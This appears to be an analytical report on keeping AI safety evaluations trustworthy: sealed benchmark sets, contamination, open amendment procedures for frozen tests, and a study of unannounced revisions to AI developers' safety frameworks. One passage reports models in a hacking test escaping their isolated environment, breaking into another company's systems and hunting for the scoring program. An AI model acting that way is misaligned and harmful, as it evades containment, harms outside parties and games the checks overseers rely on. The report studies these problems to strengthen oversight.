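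MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve. It can rotate them into the hidden set and compare scores on old and new prompts to see whether developers had tuned their systems to the old ones. It keeps its grading models secret as well, because a developer could use them to filter out responses that would score badly. If a company advertises its result, the system it sells must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. If a company breaks these rules, even by accident, MLCommons can permanently ban the system from the benchmark.

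ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, divides its hidden tasks by how much exposure they get. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set through the developers' online services, so those companies' servers receive the tasks. It keeps a separate private set for competition entries that run offline, so a leak from the semi-private set would leave the private one intact. Even so, Wohnig and colleagues rate ARC-AGI's resistance to contamination (the leaking of test material into training data) as only partial. A company could divide its own tests similarly, using one sealed set for routine checks and keeping another that never leaves an offline machine.

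### Holdouts rebuilt for public benchmarks

Researchers can build a holdout for a benchmark that is already public by creating new items to match the old ones, as they did for two image benchmarks in 2019. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents GSM1k, a holdout for the popular set of school mathematics problems GSM8k. GSM1k has 1,205 new problems, written by people without help from language models.

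Most of the work went into making GSM1k as hard as GSM8k. The team started with 2,108 problems and discarded those on which a second person got a different answer, those that failed a quality audit, and some whose answers were too large or small to match GSM8k. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release in 2021 scored about the same on both sets.

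Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. This pattern is stronger evidence than any single drop, because 1,205 problems are only just enough to detect a five-point difference. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little sign of overfitting. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so an inflated score doesn't mean a model has no real ability.

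More recent evidence suggests that the problem varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares base models' ordinary scores with scores corrected for questions the models can reproduce. On one set of science questions, the correction lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score from 98.0% to 92.7% and left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unchanged at 96.2%.

Another approach is to reword the original items and compare a model's results on the two versions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated this method on 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions, some on leaked test items and some only on legitimate training data. It concluded that contamination rarely changes model rankings, but inflated scores still matter for a safety test, which depends on a fixed threshold.

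Rewording can also miss contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer may still produce it when the question is reworded. A small gap between scores on original and reworded items is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately contaminated four models with 100 test items to measure how much of the effect this comparison misses. Newly written problems like those in GSM1k avoid this weakness, but their difficulty is harder to match to that of the originals.

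### Leaks through access to the model

To test a commercial model through its online service, the custodian has to send the sealed items to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed providers don't usually train on such data, but held some extra problems back from the final set in case it leaked. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its live items secret but sends them to some providers under standard terms of service.

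At the fictional company, developers may be able to read the logs of the server that runs the model. The custodian should therefore run the sealed tasks on a separate copy of the model and keep its logs away from the development team. If that isn't possible, each use exposes the tasks, and the custodian should retire them afterwards.

Labeling test items "held out" does not protect them if they are public. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, labels 38 scenarios as held out but publishes and scores them like the rest. It acknowledges that its results have no protection against contamination and proposes withholding those prompts next time.

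*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways in which answers can reach a model, and keeping a test set private blocks only one of them, the leaking of the items themselves. The model's training data may still include the source someone used to write an item, reports of an event that revealed the answer, or so many similar items that the model can follow a template. The model may also find the answer during the test. None of the 41 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited addressed all five.

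These routes matter differently in a test of dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a server by recalling a published description of the flaw, an attacker could use it the same way, so the success should usually count. Finding the solution file during the test is different, because a real target wouldn't contain one. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they were looking for the scoring program. Either way, a custodian should keep the solutions to sealed tasks on a machine with no connection to the test.

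### Trusting the custodian

A custodian can leak test items, choose ones that favour one company or write bad ones, and secrecy makes these problems hard to notice. The FrontierMath dispute showed that a funder's access can undermine trust in a secret test even when nobody has shown misuse. Wohnig and colleagues argue that private benchmarks shift authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

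AILuminate has potential conflicts of this kind. Its authors include employees of Google and Meta, and one of the three chairs worked at Google. MLCommons selected both companies, among others, for the first results, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included. These facts, which Ghosh and colleagues disclose, aren't evidence that anyone leaked prompts. The companies also contributed expertise that a small group of outsiders might lack. But readers need to know who could see the hidden prompts, and they can't learn that from affiliations alone. A custodian should disclose its funding and keep a list of everyone with access, including contractors.

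Outsiders also need a way to check the items. Wohnig and colleagues propose that custodians deposit hashes before the test and later reveal a random selection of items for others to examine. In each round, the custodian would retire a fixed share of the items and could release them for research. If ten of the fictional company's 100 sealed tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one faulty task about 90% of the time.

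Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three open models of different origins reached 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. *M-GATE* publishes sample items that its creators wrote in the same way as the secret ones but never used for scoring. These samples show readers the test's style and difficulty, though they don't prove that the secret items are equally good.

Hazardous tasks may be unsafe to publish even after the custodian retires them. The company could instead show a random sample to a vetted outside expert, chosen by someone other than the custodian, and let that expert report publicly on how many of the sampled tasks were faulty or unrepresentative.

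## Correcting a frozen evaluation openly

The main objection to freezing an evaluation is that it keeps bad tests in use. Tests contain errors, go out of date and become too easy as models improve. Experts wrote and vetted the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but in June 2026 its creator, Epoch AI, reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an audit had found errors in 42% of them. Under a rule against all changes, those errors would have affected every later score.

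Leaving errors uncorrected can also favour the company. If a hacking task is broken and impossible to complete, every model fails it, which makes a model more likely to pass the safety evaluation. A company could know that a fifth of its tasks are impossible and cite the freeze as its reason for not repairing them.

A frozen evaluation therefore needs a procedure for amendments. The original stays on deposit so that anyone can compare the two versions.

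### The amendment procedure

1. Whoever finds a fault describes it in writing, in terms that someone else could apply to any task. "The scorer gives credit for an empty answer" is usable, but "task 41 is unreliable" isn't.
2. Reviewers who haven't seen the model's answers or scores apply that description to every task, solved and unsolved. This is a blind item audit.
3. Someone who doesn't know which way the score will move decides whether to repair or delete each faulty task.
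4. Staff re-score the new model and earlier models on the amended test. Saved outputs are enough if only the scoring changed, but staff must rerun any task whose instructions or tools changed.
5. The company publishes the original and amended results together.
6. It lists every change and deposits a hash of the new version.

The original verdict should stand until all six steps are complete. This gives a company that wants to release a failed model a reason to finish the audit quickly.

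Blinding makes faults harder to find, because people often discover them from model outputs. If a strong model keeps disagreeing with the answer key, or finishes a day-long task in two minutes, someone should look at that task. Engineers can use such clues to propose a kind of fault for review, as long as they don't make the decision and the reviewers don't know which tasks prompted the complaint.

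*Every Benchmark is Broken*, by Gabor, describes an audit of roughly this kind on a benchmark whose tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each. Gabor gave an AI model each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. Gabor then checked by hand the 15 tasks rated 3 or below and dismissed two as false alarms. Poor coverage mostly means that a test accepts bad solutions, so a full audit also has to look for tests that reject good ones.

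Lu and colleagues set a stricter standard in their study of scoring rules. They counted a revised answer key as legitimate only if it was an official release and human experts had relabelled the data under a written protocol. They excluded ad hoc corrections and relabelling done with a model's help.

### The 16 deleted tasks

At the fictional company, the engineer deleted 16 tasks as faulty. The model had solved all of them, so the score fell from 26% to 19.6%. If all 16 faults are real, the verdict depends on how many faulty tasks a blind audit finds among the 148 that the model failed.

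| Faulty tasks among the 148 failures | Score after deleting all faulty tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 184 (19.6%) | Pass |
| 4 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | Fail |
| 46, the same rate as among the solved tasks | 36 of 138 (26.1%) | Fail |

Most kinds of fault should also appear among the unsolved tasks, and four faults there are enough to reverse the verdict. Checking a sample of the 148 wouldn't settle the matter, since it could easily miss one or two of the four.

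The first row is still possible. A scorer that gives credit for an empty answer will nearly always record a success, so that fault may occur only in tasks recorded as solved. The audit would then support the engineer, and the company would have good evidence for its pass.

Repairing the tasks would be better than deleting them. In some of the 16, the model may have broken into the server even though an empty answer would also have earned credit. Staff can check this with a corrected scorer and the saved transcripts. If four of the 16 successes were real, the score is 40 out of 200 and the model fails. If none were, the score is 36 out of 200, or 18%, and the model passes by a wider margin than after the deletions.

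Deleting tasks also affects how the limit must be stated. Under the frozen rule, a model fails if it solves at least 40 of 200 tasks. If staff shortened the test to 138 tasks and left the limit at 40, the model would pass with a score of 26.1%. The amendment therefore has to state that the limit is still 20% of the remaining tasks.

### METR's two revisions in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, revised its best-known measurement, the time horizon, twice in early 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. METR doesn't sell models, so it had no product to protect, but both times it was correcting its own work.

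The January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It generally removed or updated tasks because they had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or because a model could easily get credit without doing the work. It added tasks because the test was becoming too easy, and the additions helped raise the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

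On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one early GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This made progress since 2023 look faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and calls this a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. Shifts of that size would make a safety test with a fixed limit unreliable. The company should hold new tasks for the next frozen version, and can report results on them separately until then.

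METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. OpenAI o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the three models it compared had nearly the same horizons with either program. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from random variation. Without this comparison, readers couldn't have told whether the new tasks or the new software had changed the scores.

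The March revision corrected a statistical mistake. METR estimates a model's chance of solving a task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program should have chosen the h and β that best fit the results. Instead, it also applied a penalty that grew with β², which favoured shallow curves and pushed up the horizons of the strongest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR doesn't say who found the mistake.

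METR made the correction on 3 March. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described it in one line, with no figures. The full explanation followed on 20 March, with old and new estimates for every model. The first notice of an amendment should include its effect on results, because many readers will see only that notice.

The March explanation also covers changes that METR tested but didn't adopt. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR counted only tasks it had kept private. In another test, METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the program fitted a steeper curve to them.

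METR compared the curves by leaving out groups of related tasks and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A team could use the same test to choose a curve blind. It would commit to whichever curve predicts best, and choose it before anyone calculates how it affects the new model's score.

Corrections can't keep a test useful forever. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as already nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost everything in it. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

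### The corrected FrontierMath set

Epoch AI had underestimated for some time how many FrontierMath problems contained errors. When it first had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about one in 20 needed correcting. Its later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

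An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a warning in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that it believed most of the flags were correct and promising corrected scores after a thorough human review. This gave readers a month's notice that the old scores were unreliable. According to the 12 June changelog entry in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It also kept a link to the old version.

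Epoch AI reported that rankings stayed similar but scores rose across the board. Repairing wrong answer keys should raise scores. FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess, so a wrong key will reject many correct answers and almost never accept an incorrect one.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on unofficial leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. That is roughly 17 problems solved before and 29 or 30 after. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections could explain the whole gain only if the model had failed nearly all 12 in the old version and solved them in the new one. Some of the gain may instead come from differences between the two runs. Scoring the unchanged problems separately would show how much.

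Epoch AI found the errors in its own test, which was against its interest as the author. Its funder, OpenAI, had an interest in higher scores. OpenAI can also see all but 50 of the 300 questions it owns, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nothing in the published results suggests that the audit favoured OpenAI. Every developer's scores rose, and a model from Anthropic, a competitor, took first place on the corrected set.

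### Which steps METR and Epoch AI followed

| Step | METR, January | METR, March | Epoch AI, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | General reasons, not one for each task | Detailed, 17 days after the fix | Errors in problems, without details of each |
| Decision by someone unaware of its effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Same rule for solved and unsolved items | Not stated | Yes, one formula for all results | Review covered all tiers, but the rule is unpublished |
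| Old models re-scored | 14 of 33 | All models in the current version | A selection of notable models |
| Both results available | Yes | Yes | Old version still online |
| Every change listed | Totals, with data for both versions | Yes | Totals for each group of tiers |

The figure for re-scored models at Epoch AI comes from backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's posts. METR said it left some old models out of its re-scoring because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software, or were too weak to affect the trend.

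Blinding matters least for the March fix, since the penalty was clearly a mistake whichever way it moved the scores. It matters more when people judge hundreds of separate items. Epoch AI could also have listed its changes more fully by giving each problem's number and type of error, without publishing any secret problems.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, it looked for faults only in 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company published the audit in February 2026. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

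Those faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit left out the 362 problems that models usually solved, where a faulty test would be more likely to accept a bad solution. Deleting only those 82 would raise scores for much the same reason that the fictional model's score fell when the engineer deleted only solved tasks. A model that had solved 400 of the 500 problems and failed all 82 would go from 80% to 96%.

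OpenAI had a stake because it sells coding models that are compared on this benchmark, but it didn't use the audit to claim a higher score. It argued that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The evidence of leaked problems supports that conclusion, whatever an audit of the other 362 problems might find.

### When a correction makes a new test

After a correction as large as FrontierMath's, a limit set on the old version no longer corresponds to the same level of ability. If a company had set a release limit of 50% on the hardest tier, then by Digital Applied's figures GPT-5.5 would have passed on the old set and failed on the corrected one. The company could reasonably argue for raising the limit, because the same ability now earns a higher score, but it could also use that argument to pass a model that ought to fail.

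Scores for older models help separate the two. There is a case for a higher limit if the score of an earlier release that the company had judged safe rises from 15% to 25% on the corrected test, but not if it stays at 15%. The people who decide should see the older models' scores but not the new model's, and they should record the new limit as a separate amendment. If the limit is part of the company's safety framework, changing it also means revising the framework.

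## Comparing versions of a safety framework to find unannounced changes

Even if a company doesn't change a frozen test, it can turn a failure into a pass by rewriting the safety framework that defines failure. The fictional company would only need to change one number, which is easy to spot. But real frameworks can run to 20 pages or more, and companies reorder and reword them when they revise them, so most readers depend on the company's own summary of what changed.

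*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven AI developers' safety frameworks to measure how much the developers' own summaries of changes omit. Where a developer had published a summary, readers could learn from it what had changed, and in which direction, for only about a third of the material changes. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's summary does not identify. A reviewer, journalist or regulator can calculate it from public documents for any framework with at least two public versions.

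### Collecting the versions

A reader should save and hash each framework on the day it appears, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most fixed typos or links, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models its framework covered. The framework, still labelled version 1.1, then no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

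Zhu searched for older versions on the companies' framework pages and version histories, then in their announcement posts, then in the Internet Archive. Zhu never assumed from a gap in the numbering that a version existed. The collection also includes each company's account of each revision, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked). Related policies should be included too, since a commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved to another document.

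### From two texts to a list of changes

For each pair of consecutive versions, the comparison has five steps:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version. A commitment is a sentence in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether with "will", "aim to" or "may". A present-tense description of what the company does counts as a firm commitment. Statements about the dangers of AI or about other people's duties don't count.
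2. Find the passage in the later version that covers the same subject, wherever it now stands. Then search the later version for commitments that have no earlier counterpart.
3. Decide whether each change is material, meaning that it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and renumbering isn't. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material because such a list sets the scope, but dropping a mere example isn't.
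4. Record whether the company strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment. If it did some of both, count the commitment as weakened.
5. Read the company's account of the revision and ask whether someone who had read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Four changes from Zhu's data illustrate the possible answers to the last question.

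| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model rated "high" risk | Release it if mitigations reduce the risk enough | Changelog gives the old and new rules | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
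| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | No mention | Silent |
| xAI | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK | Criteria without a number | None published | No account |

The standard for "announced" is fairly generous. If an account names a group of commitments clearly enough for a reader to find them and correctly states the direction of change, every change in that group counts as announced.

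### Calculating the silent revision rate

Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent. Zhu defines two rates:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a vague mention as silence, and the lenient rate gives the company credit for it.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, making 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 67% (58 of 86), with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 76%. The lenient rate, which includes only those not mentioned, is 31% (27 of 86), with an interval of 23% to 42%.

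One of Anthropic's unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the basic level. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone. It announced only part of a change to when it must assess a model in full. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model's measured performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or after six months of other improvements. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic gave a new schedule of one report every three to six months but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

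In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The changelog entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a post. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the framework's eight revisions, according to its version history, but not for this one, the largest.

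A longer account doesn't necessarily come with a lower strict rate. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account had more than 14,000 words but listed only three separate items. OpenAI's changelog for its April 2025 revision had under 2,000 words and listed twelve, and its strict rate was lower, at 57%. Across the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate tended to fall as the number of listed items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58), and was less closely related to word count (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern.

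### Results across the industry

Zhu traced twelve safety framework revisions by seven developers. Eight came with an account of what had changed. The other four were all by xAI, which published no such account, so its silent revision rate can't be calculated. A ranking by that rate would therefore omit xAI, the least open of the seven companies.

| Measure | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
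| Material changes silent, strict | 252 of 392 | 64% | 59–69% |
| Material changes silent, lenient | 118 of 392 | 30% | 26–35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% | 70–80% |
| Weakenings silent, strict | 130 of 187 | 70% | 63–76% |
| Strengthenings silent, strict | 28 of 54 | 52% | 39–65% |

(Zhu gives no intervals for the last two rows; these apply the same formula to Zhu's counts. Both rows cover only revisions with an account, and the weakenings include removals and relocations.)

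The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. A new commitment doesn't make up for the loss of an old one, but a reader who sees only the 75% figure might wrongly conclude that the frameworks were simply shrinking.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears on the lenient measure, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. Much of the gap on the strict measure comes from Google DeepMind, whose two revisions contained 23 weakenings, none of them fully announced. Without Google DeepMind, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The difference runs in the same direction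 in seven of the eight revisions, though sometimes by only two percentage points.

The totals depend on how finely the coder divides a text. If a company loosens a three-part commitment and mentions the change once in passing, a coder who counts each part separately records three partly announced changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

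### How reliable the coding is

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first coding and did all the repeat codings used as checks. Anthropic's two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude favoured Anthropic, but it would be worth having people or another company's models repeat the coding. Zhu has published the texts, rules and codes needed to do this.

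The models' codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but matched less well on whether a company had announced them. There, two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

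The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate, which treats those categories alike, fell only from 67% to 64%.

Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a changelog may just be most eager to describe the new measures they worked on. The study also doesn't compare AI developers with companies in other industries, so it can't show whether 64% is unusually high. It does show that publishing changelogs doesn't remove the difficulty Stelling and colleagues described in telling adaptation from weakening.

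### Anthropic's narrower security standard in May 2025

A fully announced change can still deserve scrutiny. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, amending a footnote on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. That standard sets out how the company must protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft.

According to Anthropic's changelog, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

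Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model required it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the amendment. First, the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, which few employees were capable of. Second, the threat from a model that can automate AI research generally involved the model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

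Critics called the security requirements far too weak for a model that could automate AI research. They also suspected from the timing that Anthropic hadn't met the old standard and had narrowed it to avoid a breach. The public documents don't show whether this is true, and outsiders had no means of inspecting the company's security. When Anthropic released the model, it said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insider threats.

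The silent revision rate for version 2.2 is zero because Anthropic published a redline, so the dates are more informative here. A reviewer should place each revision on a timeline with the testing and release of the company's models. If a revision falls close to a model's testing or release, the reviewer should ask when someone first proposed the change and whether the model would have met the old rule on the day of its release.

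### Two accounts of one revision

A company may describe the same revision differently in different places. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The changelog in version 2.2 records the decision and Anthropic's reason, that the old approach would add complexity because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The entry for version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

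Critics later accused Anthropic of quietly dropping the promise. Version 2.1 did partly define the next level, by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. But someone who followed the policy only through the website wouldn't have learned that the commitment had gone. A reader should save every account the company publishes and note which ones disclose each change.

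### Anthropic's pause pledge

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised that if a new model was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, and that security wasn't in place, it would pause training until it was. Version 3.0 dropped this promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying development of a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, including when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to a delay when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, while Anthropic's own protection is weaker than theirs.

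Anthropic argued that risk depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Stelling and colleagues' assessment rests on the opposite principle, that a company that can't bring its safeguards up to the required level should commit to pausing until it can. Anthropic's argument is strongest when the company would lose a lead by pausing and would have used that lead for safety. It is weakest when several companies would each have stopped if the others had.

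The revision also made the commitment harder to check. The old trigger depended on a comparison between two models and on the state of the company's security. The new one depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgment. An executive could therefore avoid a delay by doubting the company's lead over its rivals, without altering a test result.

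Zhu counts the end of this pledge as announced, because Anthropic explained at length that it was giving up commitments of this kind. Zhu also identifies an earlier weakening that the company didn't mention in its changelog. In version 1.0, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Zhu matches this commitment with a passage in version 2.0 about acting promptly to reduce interim risk. The match is debatable, because version 2.2, two small revisions later, still promised a pause in training. A coder who matched the old commitment with that promise might see less of a weakening. Reviewers should therefore publish the passages they matched, as Zhu does, so that others can disagree.

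### Clauses that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. This was the change most likely to attract criticism, and according to Zhu, OpenAI disclosed it openly in item 11 of its changelog. The changelog left out a new footnote under which models made by compressing or fine-tuning a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. It also left out the change to outside research and government access, which affects who tests a model.

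Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the overall risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its framework. Zhu notes that this version allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

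Such clauses address a real problem, since a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a rival has, the rival can then cite that change to relax its own safeguards further. Each change would comply with the framework in force at the time. A record of who relaxed what, and when, would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

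### Google DeepMind's "2x" anchor

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model crosses it only if it "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

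Zhu treats this as a weakening because the company removed the number and the reference period. The company said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu codes the change as partly announced because that statement disclosed that thresholds had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer.

Under Zhu's own rules, though, deleting an example such as "e.g. 2x" isn't material by itself. The other two edits are stronger grounds for calling the change material. Without a reference period, nobody outside the company can calculate the rate that counts as acceleration. And without the words "can or", a model that could accelerate research doesn't cross the threshold until someone has used it that way, which may delay safeguards until after the acceleration they were meant to precede.

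### Changes in 2026

The latest revision in Anthropic's version history is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Its entry describes one change clearly and another only partly. Version 3.0 had required the company to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. The July entry includes both this rule and its replacement, which requires sharing with at least 200 employees, so readers can see that fewer people may now be able to compare the published report with the full one. In the same entry, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", but readers need the redline to find out whether the threshold went up or down.

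Some changes since version 3.0 have strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports and to request outside reviews itself.

When OpenAI publishes its planned new framework, anyone with a saved copy of the current one will be able to list the changes.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As Zhu describes it, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification".

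Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed. Under SB 53, the fictional company could publish its new framework with the explanation that it had updated its thresholds "to reflect improved evaluation methods". Even if the explanation were sincere, readers wouldn't learn from it that the limit had risen from 20% to 30%. The EU's requirement to explain how a framework changed is somewhat stronger, but a company could arguably meet it with a general description.

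So far there is no sign that the California law has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before it took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. These eight revisions are too few, and the companies too varied, to show that the law failed.

A company can also meet a legal duty through a different document from the one readers follow. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory purposes, and its changelog covers four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them, so outsiders could read Anthropic's description of the changes but couldn't check it.

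### The case for listing every change

Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The developer's staff have just edited the document and can draw up such a list far more cheaply than an outsider can reconstruct it. For the fictional company, one entry might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old rule | A model fails if it solves 20% or more of the tasks |
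| New rule | A model fails if it solves 30% or more of the tasks |
| Direction | Weaker |
| Reason | The company's stated reason, with supporting evidence |
| Effect | The current model, at 26%, fails under the old rule and passes under the new one |

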